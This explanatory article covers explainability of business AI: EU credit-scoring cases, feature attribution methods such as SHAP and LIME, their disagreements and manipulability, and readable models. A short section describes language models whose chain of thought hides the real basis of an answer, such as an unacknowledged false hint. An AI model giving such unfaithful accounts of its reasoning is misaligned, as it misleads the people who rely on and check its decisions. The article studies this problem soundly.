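# Opaque AI systems in business: what explanations can and cannot reveal about their decisions

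## Why business AI systems are opaque, and what makes an explanation faithful

Explainability is the part of AI research and regulation that deals with why an automated system produced a particular output. Banks, insurers and employers use AI systems to score borrowers, screen job applicants and advise managers. Some build these systems themselves, but many buy them from vendors. A system is opaque to anyone who receives its output but cannot find out how the inputs led to it. A credit score can therefore be clear to the statistician who designed the scoring system but opaque to the bank that bought it and the borrower whose loan depends on it.

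### One refused loan

A German case shows how unevenly this knowledge can spread. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman referred to as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies its business partners with scores of consumers' creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it used in the calculation and how it weighted them. It added that its partners made the decisions.

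Six steps lead from a borrower's records to a refusal: data, target variable, model, score, threshold and action. A borrower can ask to see the data on file, but a list of stored records does not show which ones the calculation used. OQ could infer a little from German law, which forbids scores based on address data alone and requires the data used to be demonstrably relevant. The target variable is what the developers fit the model to predict, which in SCHUFA's case is the probability of some future behaviour such as repaying a loan. Someone has to decide what counts as failing to repay, and over what period, and that decision may involve neither the borrower nor the lender.

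The model turns the facts into a score. SCHUFA's method assumes that a person will behave as other people with comparable characteristics have behaved. The company withheld from OQ which characteristics it used and how it weighted them. Her lender apparently did not know either. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case to the CJEU, observed that a lender in this position could not pass the information on because it does not have it.

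Then the lender compares the score with a threshold. The lender knows its threshold, but the applicant does not, and an agency that only sells scores does not need to. The action, here the refusal, is the only step everyone sees. A loan officer may formally make the decision, but the score can largely determine it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, reported that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and that it treated the score itself as a decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have kept referring applicants to lenders, who could not have explained the score.

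### Three sources of opacity

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the scale and structure of the model. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

Some systems are opaque because the company keeps how they work secret, to protect the product from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. SCHUFA's refusal is an example. The remedy is disclosure, which need not be public. A contract can give the buyer access, or an auditor can inspect the system and keep its details confidential.

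Disclosure does not help a reader who lacks the expertise to use it. A borrower might learn nothing from SCHUFA's formula, and many bank directors might not either. The remedy is training, or an employee who can interpret the material. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidelines on model risk from financial authorities in five countries and found that, under many of them, a bank's board is expected to understand its models well enough to challenge them. They add that regulators need to train their own staff too.

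Opacity that comes from a model's scale and structure is harder to deal with. A machine-learning model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that no developer chose and that match no concept a loan officer would use. Even its own engineers, with full access to it, may be unable to tell why it turned one applicant down. A business can choose a simpler model or use analytical tools that estimate which factors mattered, but those tools also make errors. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, gives insurers several options. They can rely on simple models and use complex ones only to check the traditional mathematics, or they can deploy a complex model together with tools that estimate the influence of each variable. If the risk is high and the tools are weak, they should consider a simpler model. Where no method gives the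 desired explanation, they should document other safeguards, such as human oversight.

A buyer who misidentifies why a system is opaque can put a lot of work into the wrong remedy. Suppose a bank negotiates full access to a vendor's code and internal weights. If the score is a weighted sum of a few dozen facts, as the word "weighting" in the SCHUFA case suggests, a competent analyst could now reconstruct any refusal. If the product is a large neural network, a model made of very many simple arithmetic units in layers, the bank gets billions of numbers that even the vendor cannot interpret, and it still cannot explain the refusal.

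### Scoring models and language models

SCHUFA's system is a scoring model, which turns a fixed list of facts about a case into a number. It outputs no reasons, so somebody has to compute them afterwards. A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, accepts any text, such as a whole application file with its covering letter, and produces text in return. By Burrell's third measure it is usually far more opaque than a scoring model, although it looks less opaque because it readily supplies reasons along with its verdict.

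Much of this text is chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers get models to write it with instructions such as "think step by step" or through training, and it often improves the answer. Whether it also explains the answer depends on what "explain" means.

### Four things that people call an explanation

An explanation of a refused loan can mean at least four things. It can be the cause, which is whatever in the applicant's file moved the score to the wrong side of the threshold. It can be a justification, which argues that the refusal was right, for instance because people with such scores often fail to repay. It can be a description of how the company calculates scores in general. Or it can be a record of what happened in this case, with the date of the query, the score, the model version, the threshold and the name of any employee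 who approved the result.

OQ received a broad description of the scoring and one line of the record, her score, but not the cause. A company in SCHUFA's position can still truthfully say it has explained its scoring, because "explaining" can mean giving any of the three. Disputes about "explainable" products often depend on this ambiguity.

Official definitions do not settle what makes an explanation faithful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed meaning of explainability among the bodies that regulate finance. US agencies define it as how an AI approach "uses inputs to produce outputs", which comes close to asking for causes. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, wants the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it, from information that is easy to follow. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines explainability as the degree to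 which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The last two definitions emphasise comprehension and presumably assume that the explanation is true, which is in doubt with a language model.

A justification can be useful even when it doesn't describe how a model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) discusses a medical model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then gives textbook reasons for it. The doctor can still check those reasons against the patient. But if the next patient resembles the training cases only superficially, the copied diagnosis may be wrong, and the doctor could not tell from the textbook reasons that the model had been matching cases.

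### Faithful and plausible explanations

The medical example shows the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually caused the output and relates them correctly. The textbook diagnosis is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, if a lending model had learned a chance correlation between defaults and the hour at which people apply, the true explanation of a refusal would seem absurd to most readers.

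Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. They wrote them for chains of thought, but the conditions apply to any account of a decision. In an invented case, a lender has a language model read applications. The model recommends refusing one and gives two reasons: debt payments of €900 a month are too high for an income of €3,000, and the applicant has been in her job for only four months.

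- Causal relevance: each stated reason must make a difference to the result. If the recommendation stays the same when the reasoning has four years in place of four months, the remark about her job was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion must really rest on the stated reasoning. It does not if a branch manager's note in the file, "probably a decline", settled the matter and the paragraph about debt came afterwards.
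- Completeness: the account must include every critical cause. It falls short if an unpaid telephone bill weighed as heavily as the debt and does not appear.
- Soundness: the reasoning must meet the standards of its field, such as correct arithmetic or compliance with the law. It fails if the text puts €900 at 40% of €3,000, when the true share is 30%.

Relevance concerns single steps, while dependence concerns whether the stated steps produced the conclusion. Barez and colleagues illustrate dependence with the school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. A model normally adds these up to 30. If the question also contains the false statement that they add up to 32, the model may write out the same derivation but put 32 in the last line, without mentioning where that number came from. The paper classes such unacknowledged influences as failures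 of relevance, dependence and completeness.

Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary. Their short definition omits soundness and asks for all the causally important factors and a correct description of how they relate. This definition is better for someone who checks decisions. If the lender's model treated 30% as 40%, a faithful explanation has to show that mistake, because an account that corrected the arithmetic would hide the reason the applicant should get her loan.

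A faithful explanation can leave out some computations. Barez and colleagues ask for a correct simplification, one that keeps the causally important parts of the process and drops the others. For the invented applicant, it would be enough to know that the debt and the telephone bill together led to the refusal, and that neither would have done so alone. The explanation could omit the billions of multiplications behind that result. This makes the standard achievable in principle, though someone still has to establish that the simplification is correct.

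### Who asks for explanations, and what they need

A supervisor wants to judge whether a model's outputs are appropriate and to hold the firm accountable for them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator's concern that nobody can critically assess results that nobody can understand or reproduce. The buyer's managers have to decide whether to rely on the system, and the staff who operate it need to know when to distrust a particular output. Under US guidance from 2011, business units should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs do not seem to make sense. The affected person needs less technical detail and more about her own case: which facts counted against her, whether they are true, and what she can contest. The insurance supervisors recommend tailoring the depth of an explanation to its audience, with far more technical material for auditors than for policyholders.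 Explanations can vary in length and vocabulary, but they should all be faithful, since a short explanation for a customer can be as false as a long one.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that all of this is harder when a firm buys its models from outside. They also doubt that regulators should always insist on explainability. They would let firms use complex models with limited explainability if those models perform better and the firm has adequate safeguards.

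Many buyers claim to be stricter than that. According to Sage's press release *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), 71% of finance leaders would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain its answers. Sage, which sells accounting and payroll software, commissioned the research and uses the release to promote its own AI as explainable. In February 2026, the research firm IDC surveyed 2,275 senior finance decision-makers and influencers at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees.

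IDC's own brief, *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* (Permenter and Bindels, 2026), is more restrained than the publicity. It reports that about one respondent in six would pay a premium of 20 to 49% for full reasoning traces and around 4% would pay significantly more, and it finds no broad willingness to pay large premiums. Sage's release reports that 54% would pay a premium but doesn't state its size. North Americans also make up 63% of the sample in the release but 46% in the brief (1,045 of 2,275). Choosing a veto in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent, so the 71% is better evidence of what finance leaders think they ought to demand than of what they buy.

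The wording of the question matters more than the percentage. In Permenter and Bindels's version, respondents would veto a system that "lacked a reasoning trace". Compare the Cloud's *UK finance professionals spend 13 hours a week validating AI outputs* puts the British figure at 73% and reports that leaders want a "human-readable" trace. Neither wording requires the trace to be faithful, and a language model can produce a readable one for any answer, right or wrong. Permenter and Bindels found in interviews that finance staff wanted something more concrete, namely the source of each figure, the assumptions the system had made and the items it had flagged as exceptions. Most of this is record and description, which an accountant can check against the ledger without knowing what happened inside the model.

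## Feature attributions: which inputs moved a score

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs, showing a lender how many points each fact about the applicant added or subtracted. Analysts usually compute it after the model has produced the score, using software that works on almost any model. Lenders can use the largest contributions to build the reason codes in a refusal letter. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a formula from game theory.

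### How SHAP divides a score

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to share a group's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in the total when they join. Because the order affects the credit, a member's Shapley value is the average of their credit over every possible order.

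Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP as a common form for several earlier methods that had applied the idea to models. The inputs take the place of the members, and the score takes the place of the winnings. For an input *i* the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

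Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, there are two orderings, and each has a weight of one half.

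Most models cannot score an applicant when some inputs are missing, so *v(S)* needs a definition. SHAP keeps the known inputs at the applicant's own values, fills in the unknown ones with values from other people, called the reference group, and averages the resulting scores. *v* is therefore the group's average score, called the base value, when no inputs are known, and the applicant's own score when all of them are. The attributions add up to her score minus the base value.

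Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that assign one number to each input and add them up, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the proof takes *v* as given and does not establish which people belong in the reference group.

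Exact calculation is also slow. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. In practice, software samples some groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of models.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a similar-looking list by a different method. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model near one case, much as a tangent describes a curve near one point. The analyst has to decide how to alter the file and how quickly the influence of distant copies fades.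 Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, under which the weights need not add up to the score. They also found a way to weight the copies so that the fitted sum's weights are Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, uses this weighting.

### One applicant, two main reasons

A hypothetical lending model shows how much feature attributions depend on the reference group. The model has two yes-or-no inputs, high debt and a short credit history. It puts the risk of default at 5% for people with neither, 15% for people with only one, and 40% for people with both. The applicant in this example has both.

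In the first reference group, half the people have high debt and a tenth have a short history, and the two are independent. So 5% of the group have both, 45% have only the debt, 5% have only the short history and 45% have neither. SHAP needs four values:

- Nothing known: 0.05 × 40 + 0.45 × 15 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.45 × 5 = 11.75%.
- Only her debt known: a tenth of the group would have a short history as well, so 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 15 = 17.5%.
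- Only her short history known: half the group would have high debt as well, so 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5%.
- Both known: 40%.

| Order of joining | Points for debt | Points for short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 17.5 − 11.75 = 5.75 | 40 − 17.5 = 22.5 |
| History first | 40 − 27.5 = 12.5 | 27.5 − 11.75 = 15.75 |
| Average | 9.125 | 19.125 |

The two averages sum to 28.25, the difference between 11.75 and 40. The short history appears to be the main reason for the high score.

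Swapping the shares, so that a tenth of the reference group have high debt and half have a short history, leaves the base value at 11.75%, but the two middle values change places: 27.5% with only the debt known and 17.5% with only the history known. Debt now gets 19.125 points and history 9.125. The applicant's "main reason" has become her debt, although the model, her details and her 40% risk are unchanged. High debt is rarer in this group than in the first, so it does more to set her apart from the average. If the lender instead compares her with a single person who has neither problem, the base value is 5% and each input gets 17.5 points.

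All three calculations are correct. Each explains why her score is higher than a reference group's, and the explanation depends on which group is used, so an attribution is incomplete unless it names the group. A lender could reasonably choose all applicants, approved applicants or the people in the training data. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) write in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the criteria for an appropriate dataset in credit lending are unclear. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods for high-stakes uses, warns that some variants are sensitive to arbitrary baselines.

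The list also hides the effect of the two problems occurring together, whichever group is chosen. Either problem alone raises the risk by 10 points, but together they raise it by 35. A faithful explanation has to show how the causes relate, and here the combination is a large part of the cause. SHAP splits the extra points between the two inputs, so a reader who sees only 9 and 19 cannot tell that the combination mattered.

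### Inputs that move together

The example assumed that debt and history were independent, but facts about real borrowers rarely are. When they aren't, the analyst has to decide how to fill in the unknown inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by drawing the unknown values from people who share the applicant's known values. To simplify the calculation, they also allow the analyst to assume independence and draw from the whole reference group.

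Suppose a model uses only debt to score applicants, although their files also contain a postcode. It gives 30% to people with high debt and 10% to everyone else. In the reference group, half the people have high debt, and they are exactly the people who live in district A. An applicant from district A with high debt scores 30%, so there are 10 points above the base value of 20% to divide between the inputs. Under the first approach, knowing either her debt or her district raises the average from 20% to 30%, and knowing the other then adds nothing, so debt and postcode get 5 points each. The lender would then tell her that her address counted against her, although the model never used it.

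If the analyst assumes that debt and postcode are independent, debt correctly gets all 10 points and the postcode gets none. But the calculation then includes people who do not exist, such as heavily indebted residents of other districts. This does not affect the result here, because the model ignores the postcode. In a model that uses both inputs, the attribution would depend partly on scores for combinations absent from the training data, which may be close to arbitrary.

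A similar confusion may have affected the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model could have used race even if COMPAS did not. Since COMPAS is secret, she can only say that this is possible. A model that doesn't use race as an input can still do harm by treating racial groups very differently, but ProPublica's method could not establish that COMPAS used race.

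Correlation also makes attributions unstable when a lender retrains its model. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one version of the model may rely on the first and an equally accurate version on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of inputs. Roughly, a faithful ranking must change when the model switches inputs but a stable one must not, so a ranking can be both only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests a practical compromise, which is to attribute points to groups of related inputs. A lender could report a total for "existing debt" without dividing it between the card balance and the monthly payments.

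*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) tested how consistently SHAP ranks inputs across credit models that differ only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start the training. Lin and Wang used XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to train 100 such models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from 2005. The models predicted defaults about equally well. Lin and Wang ranked each model's inputs by their total SHAP values. Some inputs had consistent ranks across the models, and the degree of consistency depended on how important the input was. The preprint warrants caution because its table puts precision, the share of predicted defaulters who did default, at 86.86%, identical to another measure in the table, while its other figures imply about 54%. It also ranks inputs over all accounts together, so it doesn't show whether two of these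 models would give a refused customer the same main reason.

Even a stable and correct attribution describes how the model behaves, not how the world works. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that has patients' ages but no record of whether they smoke. Even if smoking caused the disease, an attribution could point only to age or another recorded fact. Likewise, 19 points for high debt show that the model's score responds to debt, but not that debt makes this borrower default or that paying it off would make her a safer customer.

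### When methods contradict each other

Companies can often choose from several attribution tools. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards denial under one method and against it under another.

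Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes when an input changes slightly. Their data included 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each and 4,937 US defendants with seven. For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for a number of individuals, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, possibly because there were more inputs to rank. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave similar rankings, with a correlation of about 0.9.

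The methods conflict partly because they measure different things. In a model that is a plain weighted sum, the gradient for each input is its weight. SHAP, if calculated as though the inputs were independent, multiplies that weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average debt therefore gets zero points for debt, however large the weight on debt. Both numbers are right, but a manager who receives two charts titled "feature importance" would have no way of knowing that they measure different things.

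In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option. Their main reasons were that the method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its result matched their intuition (32%), and that it was the usual choice for tabular data (23%). People who choose by intuition favour the more plausible explanation and can reject a faithful one that has found something odd in the model. The paper also reports that, in a sample of only 14 respondents, 86% resolve such conflicts at work with arbitrary heuristics or do not know how to resolve them.

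Direct measures of faithfulness do not settle these conflicts, because the measures can themselves give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several. "Sufficiency" tests whether the inputs named in an explanation are enough to keep the score unchanged. "Comprehensiveness" tests whether the score falls when those inputs are removed. Suppose a model gives the same high risk score to anyone with a bankruptcy or a large unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does perfectly on sufficiency, since the bankruptcy alone keeps the score high. It gets zero on comprehensiveness, since the tax bill keeps the score high without it.

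Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of measure by how the explanation will be used, including any rules that govern that use. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for using Shapley values to select reasons for refusal, and found that the setting supported some of the bank's choices but did not settle others.

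Another response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to the goals of training, so a developer can adjust how much the methods conflict. However, two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What an attribution says about a change

An attribution can mislead readers if they take it as advice, as they often do. Even if high debt added points to a risk score, reducing the debt wouldn't necessarily lower the score. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for people with two credit accounts, 30% for people with six, 25% for people with seven and 20% for people with eight. Compared with a reference group who all have two accounts, an applicant with seven has 15 percentage points added for her accounts. Yet closing one would raise her predicted risk to 30%, while opening another would lower it to 20%.

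Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the reference data include values some distance from the applicant's, and that the model comes from a family, such as neural networks of moderate size, that is flexible enough to take almost any shape away from the applicant's values.

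Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing at choosing between two rival claims about the model near the applicant, such as "a little more income raises her score" and "a little more income lowers it". In the paper's notation, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, meaning that the guaranteed chance of accepting the first claim when it is true is no higher than the chance of accepting it when the second is true. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, then adjusts their scores for distant people until both models yield the same attribution.

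Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. For one very simple family of curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five made up of tables (including credit approvals) and three of images. They checked the attributions for 20 cases per dataset by changing the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but nobody could have known in advance when.

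The theorem does not cover models with a few yes-or-no inputs, like the one in the worked example, and the paper notes that most methods do identify the behaviour of a linear model. SHAP's arithmetic is still correct, but the theorem shows that it measures something other than what many users want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how abruptly the model can change, roughly 20,000 queries detect sensitivity to a small change over 90% of the time with no false alarms. That many queries take little time on a scoring model that runs in milliseconds.

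### When the explainer has something to hide

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a developer can deliberately build a model for which these tools return innocuous explanations. An innocuous attribution is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer had a reason to hide something.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company does not need to go that far. They distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones. A bank's engineers looking for errors in their own model are in a cooperative setting. A refused applicant who may want to contest the decision is in an adversarial one, because the bank would prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. It can try several defensible combinations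 and keep the one that suits it, without doing anything an outsider could call cheating.

In their experiments on a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but the two models' SHAP attributions could differ even where the predictions matched. In their toy credit example with two population groups, switching the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another. On a breast cancer dataset, they found that the SHAP attributions of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

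Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can check the explanations only if she can query the model, and that she can then test its decisions for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations. Access to the source code would let her rule out crude manipulation, but not determine which of several reasonable attributions was correct.

This argument is strong for a regulator but weaker for an applicant, who cannot query the model and may have no other source of information. Bordt and colleagues would say that a slanted explanation can be worse than none, because it makes the decision look objective. They go too far in claiming that a complicated model has no "true reason" for a decision at all. In the worked example, the four risk figures are true and fully determine the result, but there is no single correct way to divide 40% between two inputs. A regulator or a contract could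 narrow the company's discretion by fixing the method and the reference group in advance, but the company would still choose the model.

Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and its user as one party. But when a bank buys a model from a vendor, their interests can differ, because the vendor wants a sale and the bank wants to know about defects. Attributions in a sales demonstration therefore deserve some of the suspicion that an applicant might feel towards the bank.

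### Models that people can read directly

For important decisions, Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. A readable model might be a short list of rules or a points table that shows the applicant's total. The model itself is the explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent how it works.

She argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the company could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which. Her argument is persuasive against a simple copy of a complex model, but less persuasive against an explanation of a single decision, which only has to be a correct simplification.

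Rudin notes that a judge using a readable model can see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime and can allow for that. She also notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data that come as tables of meaningful facts, which include most credit data. Recent tests mostly support her. The strongest readable method in several of them is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, so an analyst can read an applicant's points from a set of charts. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular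 Data* (2026), EBM scored 0.9080 on average over 24 real datasets, against 0.9094 for LightGBM, an opaque method based on many decision trees. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs in 10,000.

Other results are less favourable to readable models. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a readable model that matched or beat XGBoost on 3 datasets and lost on 11. In classification tasks, it closed a median of 31% of the gap between simple additive models and XGBoost. The choice of readable method also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets and found that EBM was among the best at predicting quantities, while methods that search for very compact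 models took much longer to train. For a lender with millions of accounts, even a small loss of accuracy may cost more than the explanations are worth.

Readability is also a matter of degree. In the 2026 comparison of EBM and LightGBM, EBM has an average complexity of 2,278 on the real datasets, and few loan officers would find thousands of components easier to follow than a SHAP chart. The more compact models proposed in the same paper trail the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have quite different curves, so a company can still choose the version it prefers to show. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this. Points tables also cannot process free text such as a covering letter, so Rudin's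 argument helps least with the language models that many firms now use.

Another obstacle is that a vendor charging for each score has little reason to sell three rules that the customer could copy onto a card. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome this.

The invented lending model is small enough to read directly. It starts at 5% and adds 10 points for high debt, 10 for a short history and 15 more if an applicant has both. These figures don't depend on the reference group, and they show the effect of the combination, which SHAP hid. But if a refusal letter has to name one main reason, someone at the bank still has to decide how to divide the last 15 points between debt and history.

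## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

A refused applicant can rarely inspect the model, so she depends on what the law requires the company to tell her. In the EU, most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, she can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, a phrase the regulation doesn't define.

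### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on its meaning, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman referred to as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had already given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything else.

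In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not tell how her score had been produced from what the agency had disclosed. The decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declared itself satisfied. CK sued again. The administrative court in Vienna noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. It asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose to her.

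The CJEU answered that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her data the agency used. A company can't avoid this duty by saying its calculations are complex. If the agency had assessed her in two ways with opposite results, it had to explain the difference. The word "actually" therefore implies something close to a faithful explanation, since a general account of how the agency calculates scores would not have explained why CK failed.

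The court also held that a company does not meet the duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which people who were given more detail about how an algorithm worked showed worse judgement on average. But whoever writes the short version decides what to leave out, and the formula would have been valuable to an expert acting for CK.

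Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. The CJEU held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Data Protection Report asks whether every authority has the technical expertise to do this well. It also finds it unclear what a company owes if its own developers don't fully understand the model, since an explanation might then only be approximate.

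### What courts and regulators did with the ruling

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade association within two weeks. It warned that a general description of the scoring would probably not be enough, that the explanation had to fit the individual case, and that it could fine companies that did not comply.

The Datenschutzbehörde's most informative later case involved the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. A man had engaged a service company to sign energy contracts for him, and in October 2023 the company applied to the supplier on his behalf. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another refusing him because of his credit standing. The supplier was handling up to 10,000 applications a month, and the Datenschutzbehörde concluded in its 2025 decision that no one could have checked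 the application, queried the database, reached a decision and written the message within a minute. KSV1870 argued, much as SCHUFA had, that it merely supplied information and that the supplier made the decision, while the supplier referred the man to KSV1870 for an explanation of the score.

The authority gave both companies four weeks to tell him, in terms an average person could understand, which of his data went into the score, what statistical principles were used, how much each input raised or lowered it, and how the score could affect a contract. The order covers the supplier even though it did not calculate the score, so a firm that buys scores needs enough information from the vendor to explain them. The authority also barred KSV1870 from scoring the man for automated decisions without his consent.

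KSV1870 had already treated a line in one of his complaint letters as a request for correction, rechecked his score by hand and lowered its estimate of the risk. But by the time the supplier offered him another tariff, he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere.

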